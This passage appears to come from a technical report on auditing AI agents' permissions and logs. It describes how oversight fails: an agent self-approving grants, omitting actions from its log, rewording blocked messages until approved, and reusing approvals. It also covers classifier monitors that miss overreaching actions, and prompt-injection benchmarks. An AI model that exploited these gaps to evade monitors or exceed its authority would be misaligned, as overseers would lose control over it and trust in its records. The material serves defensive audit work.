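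Coverage matters most. Suppose the auditor reads only the agent's log, and the claim is true of some history. If the agent also sends one email without a grant and fails to log it, the claim becomes false but the auditor's records stay the same. By the lemma, no sound rule can return "supported" on those records, and this holds for any history in which the claim is true. The same argument applies when the auditor has independent records, if an extra violating email could leave them unchanged. For example, a gateway log does not help if the agent can reach a second mail server.

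A similar argument applies to authorization. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file. If the independent records don't show that approval for an action, they could be the same even if nobody gave it. This is true when only the agent's interface recorded the approval, or when the authorization server recorded an approval without the file name, since the person may have approved a different file.

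The third corollary is that protecting a log's integrity cannot make up for a failure of the coverage condition. Integrity means that nobody altered the entries after they were written. Signatures protect it, and so do hash chains, which link each log entry to the one before. But if the agent sends an email without logging it, no entry changes, and every signature still verifies.

One email can therefore refute the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about all emails, including any that the agent didn't log. The three corollaries give only necessary conditions, so an auditor who meets them all may still need to show, for example, that no email can bypass the gateway.

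Refuting the March claim is harder than the phrase "one exception" suggests, because the violation is a missing grant, which the auditor can show only with a complete log. A claim that the agent obeyed a ban on emailing a certain competitor would be easier to refute, since one trustworthy record of such an email from the agent would be enough.

### When the independent record is wrong

All these results depend on the accuracy of the independent writers. If the gateway fails to log some deliveries, the auditor may wrongly support the claim. If the authorization server loses a grant without anyone noticing, or the gateway attributes a person's email to the agent, the auditor may wrongly find a violation.

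Collusion is worse because matching the three logs will not reveal it. If the team running the authorization server adds a backdated grant for tx-23, the email appears to comply. In the model, the server is then part of the audited party, so the auditor needs records from some other, independent writer.

This is a serious weakness for an outside auditor, because Zhao and colleagues treat a single team as the audited party. The gateway and the authorization server belong to other teams in the same firm, but an outside auditor is auditing the whole firm. A manager with authority over all three teams could in principle have all three logs changed. Zhao and colleagues note in their worksheet that no party outside the firm holds a checkpoint of the agent's log, meaning a dated fingerprint that would expose later edits. Outside checkpoints of all three logs would help detect backdated entries,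 but not false entries made at the time. An auditor with more serious doubts could ask some recipients to confirm what they received, as financial auditors ask banks to confirm balances. This would still count as read-only as long as the replies don't go to the agent's mailbox.

The assumptions about people and invented entries are also open to doubt. An agent using a browser where alvarez is already signed in might be able to approve its own grant, and the server would record the approval as his. A faulty harness could log an email that the agent never sent, and Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment that tested logs with both invented and missing entries. Neither possibility makes the proofs wrong, but an auditor should state which assumptions a verdict relies on and how they were checked.

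### Checking policies on incomplete logs

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before firms deployed language-model agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks privacy rules against incomplete logs. It treats each basic statement, such as "the hospital sent this message to this doctor", as true, false or unknown. The algorithm evaluates whatever the log can settle and returns a "residual policy" containing only the conditions that still need checking.

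Their approach fits P-7 well. In simplified logical notation, the policy is

∀e (sent(e) → ∃g covers(g, e)),

which means that for every email *e* that the agent sent, there is a grant *g* that covers it. Applied to the March records, this becomes a list of conditions joined by "and": tx-19 had a grant, tx-23 had a grant, tx-31 had a grant, and so did every email that has not yet come to light. The algorithm always adds that last condition, since a later log may contain emails that the current one lacks.

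The condition for tx-19 is true, so the claim now depends on the others. If the log of grants is complete for tx-23, the condition for that email is false, which makes the whole claim false. Without tx-23, the auditor would still have to settle tx-31 and the emails not yet seen. Because "and" joins the conditions, one false condition is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it requires every condition to be true.

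Garg and colleagues prove that the residual policy is equivalent to the original one under any extension of the log, so an auditor can keep working from the shorter version as evidence arrives. They also prove that a verdict of true or false doesn't change when new information is added. That result assumes new information fills gaps and never corrects earlier entries. If the firm discovers in May that the gateway's clock was wrong in March, the auditor has to start again.

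They distinguish four kinds of incompleteness, and an audit of an agent can involve all of them. A log may lack entries about the past, such as those for the hour the firm lost. Relevant facts may be recorded in another system's log, as grants are. They may not exist yet, as when a policy gives someone 30 days to respond, or they may depend on human judgment. In one constructed example, Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and someone in the records department sends her a message on day 11. The policy requires a reply at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. The algorithm confirms that the message met the 30-day deadline, but a person must judge whether it contained her record and whether an earlier reply was feasible.

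Real rules contain many such judgments. Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses on transmitting information in the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They estimated that software could settle every basic statement in 17 of them and at least 80 per cent of the statements in another 24. In the other 43, about half, people would have more to decide. Software can settle much more of P-7, because the firm defined approval by a recipient and a hash rather than by whether the disclosure was reasonable.

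The published version of this work, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that the algorithm ran fast enough for practical use on simulated logs. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, describes a study at Google that checked access policies against two years of real logs, with roughly 26 billion events from about 35,000 computers. Checking each policy took between 2 and 12 hours on 1,000 computers. Many policies in this field, like P-7, require authorization for every action of a certain kind. The volume of an agent's logs is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least where the policy is precise enough for software to check.

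Basin and colleagues give another reason why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it. Computer scientists call a rule that something bad must never happen a safety property. A finite series of events can show that someone broke such a rule, but not that nobody ever will. Limiting the claim to March removes this difficulty because March is over, but unrecorded actions remain a problem.

Log entries can also arrive late. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, developed a monitor for systems where messages to the monitor can be delayed or lost. According to the retrospective, the monitor treats gaps as unknown and never has to retract a verdict. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses the term "silent false all-clear" for the mistake such methods try to avoid, in which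 a monitor reports no violation and intact evidence although a violation took place. According to the same paper, a later report can also overturn a claim that something did not happen. The finding against tx-23 includes such a claim, that no grant existed, so an auditor should check whether the authorization server was still waiting to write entries when the firm exported its log.

### Whether the method leaves too much undecided

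A sceptical customer could object that an audit of this kind will nearly always end in "undecidable", and the worked case seems to support the objection. Taken separately, four of its five states leave the March claim undecidable and the fifth contradicts it. But Zhao and colleagues chose the states to illustrate problems, and they acknowledge that they did not test the method. They propose a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the evidence and count the correct and incorrect verdicts. Until someone runs such a test on realistic records, how often audits will end in "undecidable" remains a guess.

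An undecidable verdict comes with the name of the missing record, so the firm can fix the gap before the next audit. In the worked case, the firm could have the gateway log which program sent each email. But this does little to help a customer who has to decide now, and some gaps will remain. For six common claims, Zhao and colleagues list what records still can't show, including what an approver understood and whether some action bypassed every recorded path.

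The verdict also gives a dishonest operator an incentive to lose logs. If the firm had lost the server's log for 6 March, tx-23 would have been undecidable, and the audit would not have contradicted the March claim. Reporting the loss separately, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, reduces this incentive only if customers treat a lost log as seriously as a violation.

A customer can deal with this by negotiating a different claim, that the firm will produce a matching grant for every email in the gateway's log. An auditor can decide that claim even when a grant is missing, because failing to produce it is itself a breach, so tx-31 would count against the firm. This is harsher, because a firm that followed P-7 perfectly could still fail the audit over a storage fault. It seems reasonable where the firm controls the logs and the customer doesn't. The claim still covers only emails that the gateway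 logged, not email sent by another route.

### What assurance practice adds

Another reply to the objection comes from professional auditors, who routinely reach conclusions on incomplete evidence. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. Before accepting work under it, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao and colleagues adapted their definition from these preconditions. They use the policy and its version as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the logs as the evidence. They leave out materiality, sampling and auditor independence, and they say that their verdicts are not assurance opinions.

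The distinction between occurrence and completeness comes from ISA 315, an auditing standard on identifying the risk of misstatements in financial accounts. Occurrence means that recorded events really happened, and completeness means that the records include every event that happened. To test occurrence, the auditor picks an email in the agent's log and looks for it in the gateway's log. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the gateway's log and looks for each email in the agent's, which is how the extra email was found. Occurrence matters a great deal for a company's revenue, because a company that wants to look profitable may invent sales. An operator who wants its agent to look obedient has more reason to leave actions out, so completeness is the more important test here.

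Assurance practice is less strict than the same-records lemma. A sound rule must be right in every possible history, however improbable, whereas reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels under ISAE 3000, requires the practitioner only to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Suppose the auditor has read the network settings, found that only the gateway can send external mail, and matched every delivery to a grant. A secret route may still be conceivable, but it seems reasonable for an assurance practitioner to judge it improbable enough to conclude that the firm followed P-7. When the agent's log is the only record, however, an omitted email isn't far-fetched. A practitioner who cannot obtain enough evidence may have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one, which is close to calling the claim undecidable.

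A random sample can't show that every email had a grant. If 5 per cent of the emails in a large log lacked a grant, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore good evidence that the true share is below about 5 per cent. A sample from the agent's log also can't include emails that the agent never logged. Auditors sample largely because checking documents by hand takes so much work, but software can match every delivery to the log of grants. Sampling is more useful for questions that require reading, such as whether the attachments had anything to do with the agent's task.

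Materiality is a more helpful addition. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. One email without a grant contradicts a claim about "every" email, whether it contained a lunch menu or a client's confidential file. The customer needs to know which it was, so the auditor should report the importance of an exception alongside the verdict. A firm could also build a tolerance into its claim, for example by stating that at least 99.9 per cent of the emails had a grant, so that one exception among several thousand would not contradict it. The firm would have to set that threshold in advance, and the auditor would still need a complete count of the emails to calculate the actual percentage.

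Limited assurance is the lower level of assurance under ISAE 3000. The practitioner does less work and typically reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. If an agent's only record is its own log, that statement could be accurate but still mislead readers, who may think it means the agent obeyed its policy. A report that uses this wording should also name the actions that no independent record covers.

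## What the configuration must show

A claim that the document agent cannot email strangers is about what the agent can do, so an auditor can check it against the configuration, unlike the claim about March's emails. The auditor does this by working out the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can do under all the policies, defaults, credentials and exceptions that apply to it.

Suppose that every email has to pass three components: the harness, a policy engine at the gateway, and the mail system itself. Let *H* be the set of calls that the harness passes on, *P* the set that the policy engine allows, and *C* the set that the mail system accepts with the agent's credentials. The effective permissions are the calls that belong to all three sets:

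E = H ∩ P ∩ C

If the policy engine only logs its decisions, *P* restricts nothing and E = H ∩ C. An auditor who overlooks a restriction will overestimate what the agent can do and raise a false alarm. Overlooking an exception or a log-only setting is worse, because the auditor will underestimate what the agent can do.

### The settings an auditor needs

An agent often takes its rules from several files, and the auditor needs all of them, along with their order of precedence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads settings from five places, listed here from highest to lowest precedence: the organisation's managed settings, the command line, and local, project and user files. According to Anthropic's documentation, a setting from a higher place normally overrides one from a lower place, but permission rules from all five are combined. Claude Code first checks the rules that deny a call,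 then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first one that matches. A deny rule in a user's file therefore overrides an allow rule from the organisation. But an organisation can make Claude Code ignore the permission rules in user, project and local files, so an auditor can't tell whether a project file's permission rules have any effect without reading the managed settings.

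Claude Code has a screen that lists every permission rule and the file it came from, and an auditor should ask for its output. The calculation should exclude the instructions developers write for the model, because those influence what the model attempts, while the software enforces the permission rules regardless.

The auditor also needs the defaults, which determine what happens when no rule matches, and the list of tools with their schemas, which may limit arguments such as an email's recipient. General-purpose tools make the list harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which it describes as nearly equivalent. If an agent may run any Python script, removing its email tool may not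 stop it from sending email, because a script can do that too.

The auditor also needs to see each credential's scope, meaning the operations and resources the credential covers. A scope restricts the agent only if some component checks each call against it and can refuse the call.

An agent that works under its user's login also inherits that user's access, so its permissions differ from one user to the next. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user and the operator to the main agent, then to any sub-agents it starts, and finally to the tools. They warn that sub-agents may have their own credentials. In Claude Code, a sub-agent sees the main agent's instructions in place of the user's messages, so any task looks fully authorised from inside the sub-agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for checking a task before the main agent hands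 it over.

Finally, the auditor needs the approval settings and any exceptions to them, including those that users create themselves. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An approval step in the organisation's policy may therefore no longer apply to much of what the agent does.

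### Blocking and log-only modes

A policy engine can evaluate every call correctly without stopping any of them. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, an operator can attach a policy engine to the gateway between an agent and its tools. The engine allows a call only if some policy permits it and no active policy forbids it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two separate settings that determine whether the engine's decisions have any effect.

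The engine is set to either ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY, and each policy is set to either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. A policy can block a call only when the engine is on ENFORCE and the policy is on ACTIVE. If the engine is on LOG_ONLY, it records that it would have refused the call, but the gateway lets the call through.

An auditor could easily misread an export of these settings. In AWS's example, a log-only policy has the status "ACTIVE", because the status field is separate from the enforcement mode. A spreadsheet that kept the status but dropped the mode would make the policy appear to block calls. The engine's setting is stored with the gateway, so an export of the policies alone would omit it. The auditor can't safely assume a default for the missing setting, because AWS's guide calls ENFORCE the default, while *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists the setting as required.

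AWS recommends testing policies in log-only mode before enforcing them, so a log-only policy isn't a sign of bad faith. The service counts the requests where a log-only policy would have changed the decision. For a policy that forbids something, a count above zero means the engine allowed calls that the policy would have stopped.

### Whether the agent can email a stranger

Suppose that, after the email to the press address on 6 March, the firm decides to check outgoing mail at the gateway. The auditor reads four settings in turn to find out whether the document agent can still email a stranger. The configuration is invented, but the products described above have similar mechanisms.

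| Setting | Can the agent email a stranger, given the settings read so far? | Conclusion if only this setting is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation rule: the harness refuses email to outsiders other than the firm's outside lawyer, unless a project file makes an exception | No | Yes |
| Project file: for this matter, the agent may email anyone | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Token scope: the agent's token covers only the lawyer's address, and a gateway policy forbids email to anyone else | No | Yes |
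| Gateway setting: the policy engine is on LOG_ONLY | Yes | No (wrong) |

The answer changes with every row, and the final answer is yes. If the firm withholds the organisation rule or the token scope, the auditor still reaches the right answer, because neither restriction stops the email. If it withholds the project file or the log-only setting, the auditor wrongly concludes that the answer is no.

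The log-only setting is the easier of the two to miss. An auditor who hasn't seen it has a strict token and a matching gateway policy, and so has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Precedence matters just as much, because if the organisation's rule overrode project files, the harness would block the email and the gateway's setting would make no difference.

### Every version in force in March

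Suppose the firm installs the policy engine in log-only mode on 9 March and switches it to ENFORCE on 20 March. An export from April would show an agent that cannot email strangers, but until 20 March the agent could email anyone. To judge the whole month, the auditor needs every version of the configuration in force during March, the time each one took effect, and the account that made each change. The auditor can then compare each email with the settings in force when the agent sent it.

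The record of changes has to cover each policy's mode as well as its text. In AgentCore, an administrator can move a policy from ACTIVE to LOG_ONLY and back without changing its identifier, name or text. Someone could switch off a rule for an afternoon, and the text in the firm's version-control system would look the same throughout. The record can't place a change to the exact second, because AWS says an update takes a few seconds to take effect.

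Permissions can change even when nobody edits a file. Claude Code can start in a mode where the user approves most risky actions, or in auto mode, where a second model reviews them. According to Anthropic, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283, whereas earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans. Unless another setting fixes the mode, a software update can therefore replace a human approver with a model. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and restores them when the user leaves it, without changing the settings file. The auditor therefore also needs the software version and the mode of each session.

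Most permission changes are more gradual. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* warns that agents accumulate permissions, and that a firm which reviews them once a year may not notice for months. It recommends immediate alerts when permissions change, long-term storage of activity logs, and reviews with dated findings. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers describe how exceptions pile up through decisions that each seem sensible, and they found nobody publicly named as responsible for keeping access policy current. Each company may well have given someone that job internally, so an auditor should ask who is responsible.

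### Proving something about every possible request

A simulator tests only the requests that someone thinks of, whereas a solver can consider every possible request. The analyst translates the policy into a logical formula whose variables are the parts of a request, such as the sender, the action and the recipient. To check that the policy never allows an external email without a grant, the analyst asks the solver to find a request *r* for which

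allow(r) ∧ external(r) ∧ ¬granted(r)

is true, meaning that the policy allows *r*, the recipient is external and no grant covers the email. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the policy refuses every email of this kind, including ones that nobody imagined. If there is one, the solver can produce it as a counterexample.

The same method can compare two versions of a policy. The analyst searches for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. If none exists, the edit did not widen the agent's access. This would help an auditor with thirty versions from March, because only the edits that widened access need close reading.

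*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that applies this method to AWS access policies. AgentCore's policies are written in Cedar, a language that AWS designed with analysis in mind. *Cedar* (Cutler et al., 2024) explains that the language leaves out loops, among other things, and that its analyser can translate policies into formulas that a solver can, in principle, always decide.

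The proof is only as good as the translation and the facts behind it. If the firm's list of internal domains includes a public webmail provider by mistake, the solver will treat strangers with webmail addresses as colleagues. Nor does a proof about the policy's text cover the engine's mode, the harness's rules or a second route to the mail system. (Whether the exported policy is the one running is a separate question.)

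### When an agent can pass on rights

These methods analyse a fixed set of permissions. If the agent can edit its own settings, issue credentials or start sub-agents, the auditor also has to consider every set of permissions the agent could create.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. If certain rights are present, a command can add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

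Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Rows stand for squares of the tape, rights for the symbols on them, and each command carries out one step of the machine. The right in question appears only if the machine reaches a chosen state. An algorithm that could always predict this would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved no algorithm can do.

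The theorem rules out a method that works for all such systems, but many are still easy to analyse. For example, if no command can create new rows or columns, there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle check them all. An auditor should therefore look for settings that keep the agent's system easy to analyse, such as a rule that the agent cannot change its own permissions and a limit on the sub-agents it can start.

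It also helps if delegation can only narrow rights, as Surapani and colleagues say it does in well-formed systems. A sub-agent then receives only rights that at least one of its delegators held. But they point out that chains of delegation can merge, and that the combined rights may be dangerous. If one agent may read a client's folder and another may email outsiders, a sub-agent that receives both rights can send the folder to a stranger, which neither delegator could do.

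### Approvals that a model decides

Claude Code's auto mode has a default rule against agents changing their own permission settings, but a language model applies it. Anthropic introduced auto mode because people had largely stopped reading permission prompts, and later reported that users approve 97 per cent of them.

In Anthropic's original design, a model called the classifier reviews the agent's tool calls, except for file reads, edits inside the project folder and calls that match the user's narrower allow rules, which go ahead without review. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged.

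An auditor needs to see which model and version made the decisions, and the full instructions it received. Anthropic's instructions are a fixed text with three parts that the customer can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block and what to exempt. The auditor also needs the list of calls that skip the classifier, any numerical threshold, and the measured error rates, with the test that produced each one.

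The full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Because the first test covered only 52 actions, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For instance, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

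In a later study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. They caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. This is good evidence that auto mode's classifier catches more dangerous commands than inattentive people do, though the testers were not working on their own projects and may have had less reason to care. Anthropic also reports that the classifier's miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 per cent after the company strengthened it. Anthropic published all of these figures about its own product.

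besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a separate test, gives a much worse figure. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, and about 70 per cent even among the kinds of action that the classifier reviews. The scenarios deliberately varied the scope and risk of the task, so the figure may not reflect ordinary use. But an operator that quotes a vendor's miss rate should show that it holds for the operator's own tasks and its own version of the instructions.

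With an ordinary rule, an auditor can work out from the policy and the call what the decision should have been. But a classifier can produce different decisions for the same policy and call, depending on the model version and the rest of the conversation. Anthropic can also change the classifier, as it did after Apollo's tests, without the operator editing the policy. The auditor can therefore at best estimate from the policy how often the classifier enforces it.

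An operator can still show that a particular version of the classifier reviewed every call of a certain kind. It can also put absolute bans into ordinary rules. Anthropic warns that a developer's allow entry can override an organisation's "soft" block inside the classifier, but a deny rule in the managed permission settings stops the call before it reaches the classifier. P-7 requires approval by a signed-in person, so a model's approval would not satisfy it, however accurate the model is.

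Written policies can now also depend on models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces policies that use the results of AWS's content filters. In one of AWS's examples, a policy forbids a call if the filter's confidence that the user's message is violent exceeds 0.7. A solver could prove that the policy refuses every call above that threshold, but it can't determine which messages will exceed it, so the auditor also needs the filter's test results.

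### Finding permissions the agent does not need

An agent's effective permissions may comply with every rule and still be too broad. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial firm whose agents helped check customers' identities and had broad service-account permissions. Nobody had found any misuse, but auditors found that the agents could do more than a single case required and that the access review gave no justification for the extra access.

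Software can help to find such excess, but the evidence for how well it works is mixed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested methods that look for unneeded capabilities in 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged capabilities that really are excess) with recall (the share of excess capabilities that the method flags):

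F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method can get a respectable score by flagging everything. About 43 per cent of the capabilities in the collection counted as excess, so flagging every capability gives a precision of 0.43, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.60. The table compares this baseline with a scanner that combines five fixed rules and with Llama-3.3-70B, a language model used as a judge.

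| Source | How the researchers decided what was excess | Flag everything | Five rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two other models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | Two other models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| mcp | Two other models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| injecagent | Tools meant for an attacker | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| sweagent | Capabilities unused in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
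| synthetic | Extra capabilities that the researchers added | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
| All | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

Overall, the five rules beat the baseline by only 0.053, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.030 to 0.077. The model beat the rules by 0.048 on the configurations that both scored.

The highest scores, on injecagent, are the least informative because the needed tool always comes first in its configurations. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, finds all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms. On sweagent, no method clearly beat flagging everything, and the labels are doubtful because an agent may need a capability that it didn't use in one run. For the same reason, an auditor who treats every unused permission as unnecessary may be wrong.

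That leaves crewai and n8n as the best evidence that these methods detect real excess, since the methods' advantage over the baseline on those two sources held up under the researchers' checks. But of the three sources that models labelled, the models agreed least on these two. An auditor could use such a tool to decide what to look at first, but shouldn't report its output as a finding. The model also failed to give a usable answer for five configurations, including the kind an auditor would most want help with, a server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them labelled excess.

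## What the decision and action records must contain

To find out what the document agent did with its permissions in March, the auditor needs records of its decisions and actions. The fields in those records matter more than the number of records.

Nian and colleagues proved that a policy is undecidable if the relevant log entries all lack a field it depends on. One omission can affect many policies, because a field left out of a log's format is missing from every entry. Without attachment hashes, the auditor can't check P-7, a ban on sending one particular file, or a limit on how many outsiders may receive the same file.

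The auditor may be able to recover a missing field from another log. The agent's log can omit the hash if the gateway computes one for each attachment, but both logs must then include an identifier that links the two entries. The agent's entry for tx-31 lacked this identifier, which was part of the reason that email stayed undecidable.

Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from the share of necessary fields retained for each logged action. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries and the returned data has perfect coverage, although nobody could reconstruct any of the calls from it.

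### The fields that P-7 requires

An operator can work out what to log from the wording of its rule. P-7 lets a file leave the firm by email only if a signed-in person has already approved that recipient and that file. To check compliance, the records need the recipient's address, to show whether the file left the firm; a hash of the file rather than its name, to show that it was the approved file; an approval from the authorization server, to show that a signed-in person gave it; and times precise enough to show that the approval came before the email.

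The table compares two possible entries for tx-19, the email of 4 March. The policy version, user, grant number and times come from the worked example in earlier sections, and the other values are invented.

| What the auditor needs to know | Inadequate entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom | "agent" | Document agent, session s-204, for user "alvarez" |
| What the agent tried to do | "email" | Call c-19 to the email tool, first attempt |
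| Recipient | "external" | lawyer@example.com |
| File | "contract.pdf" | Hash 7d1f… |
| Rule | None | P-7, version 3, in blocking mode |
| Approval | "approved: yes" | Grant g-5531, issued at 10:02:11 |
| Decision | "success" | Allowed at 10:02:14 |
| Result | "success" | Gateway delivery m-7702 at 10:02:15 |

The inadequate entry could describe an email that broke P-7 just as well as one that complied. "Approved: yes" doesn't show who approved what, so it is no better than the chat confirmation for the press email. "Success" could mean that the decision point allowed the call or that the gateway delivered the email. If the entry's only time were "10:02", the auditor couldn't tell whether the approval came before the email, since both happened within that minute. Even with the adequate entry, the auditor can establish the order only if the server's and gateway's clocks agree to within about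 three seconds.

Surapani and colleagues use a longer list to describe a tool call: the chain of people and agents whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where the content behind the request came from. P-7 does not depend on the last item, but an auditor would need it to find out why the agent emailed the press address, because the agent may have read a document that told it to. A log can therefore be enough to judge whether a rule was broken without explaining the cause of the violation.

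### Refusals, retries, approvals and hand-offs

Nian and colleagues give an example of an email that looks compliant in a log of completed actions. A policy check blocks the agent's first version, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent behaved properly throughout or kept rewording a forbidden message until somebody let it through.

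Some monitoring software leaves refused calls out of the record that the agent works from. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's calls against data protection rules and keeps two records. The first contains only the events that the monitor let through, and the agent continues from it. The second also includes the calls that the monitor blocked or edited, with the reason for each decision. An auditor needs the second record, but an operator could easily hand over the first by mistake, since both are genuine logs of the same run.

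Even if a log records refusals, an approval step may be missing from it. The agent may never have asked for approval, or it may have asked and the log missed the request. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and they treat this as an open problem. Such markers would distinguish an approval request that nobody answered from one that the agent never made.

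An agent can repeat an action that a person approved only once, even when every call has a valid approval. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain that an agent may retry a step, change its plan or resume after a crash, and obtain a fresh single-use token each time from the same human approval. Suppose a person approves one payment to a supplier, the agent crashes after the bank accepts it, and the restarted agent pays again. Each payment has its own fresh token, and the log shows an approval for both. The auditor can spot the reuse only if each entry carries the approval's identifier and the token issuer counts how often the approval was used. The issuer must store this count outside the agent's own history, because restoring an earlier state can erase the first payment from that history.

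P-7 doesn't limit how many times the agent may send an approved file to an approved recipient, so a duplicate email would comply. A payment rule should probably include such a limit, which would make the count one of its required fields.

Hand-offs between agents can hide who started a task. In another example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call to the service, but not that A initiated the task or that B selected the add-on at runtime. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the task, the permissions the sub-agent received and the result it returned. An auditor can then check mechanically that the sub-agent received no permission that its delegator lacked.

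They also ran 240 artificial multi-step tasks to test how much a log of tool calls alone would miss. Half the tasks had planted faults, such as a reused approval or a sub-agent with excessive permissions. Using only the log of tool calls, their checks found 16.7 per cent of the faulty runs and raised no false alarms. Using a common format for tracing AI software, the checks found 23.3 per cent but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the sound runs, because the format held no lasting record of approvals. Using their own format, which also covers memory, summaries, hand-offs and restored states, the checks found 98.3 per cent and raised no false alarms.

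The last figure is less impressive than it looks because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and also designed the format, which has fields for them. But the comparison does show that some violations leave no trace in a list of tool calls, and that fuller records take little storage. Theirs averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand events. They keep the documents in a separate store with restricted access and log only hashes and identifiers, and the auditor needs only a hash for P-7.

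### What public records of agent runs leave out

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tries to check rules like P-7 on existing records of agent runs, taken from three public collections that researchers built to study attacks and unsafe behaviour. AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can steer an agent, STAC contains chains of calls that look harmless individually, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Because these are benchmark traces rather than production logs, they don't show how well companies log their agents.

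Kekatos and colleagues converted the recorded calls into a stream of events and checked it against five general rules, without running any agents. Each rule required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rules flagged the final harmful step in 71.8 per cent of 483 STAC chains. In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the 123 runs with no attack.

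The false alarms come from the missing approvals. If a log never records approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

No explicit approvals were found in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six were found in 483 STAC chains, and two in 571 R-Judge records. All three collections recorded the order of the calls but had no real timestamps, so an auditor could not use them to check, for example, that an approval was less than a day old.

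Better logging alone would not have supplied the approvals, because nobody can approve anything during an AgentDojo run. The user sends one message at the start, and the agent then works without further input from the user. To find out whether this was typical, Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents and instructs them to get the user's confirmation before changing a booking or an order.

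| Collection | Recorded runs | User messages per run, on average | Runs with an approval before the relevant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC | 483 | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 1,980 | 7.08 | 52.5% |

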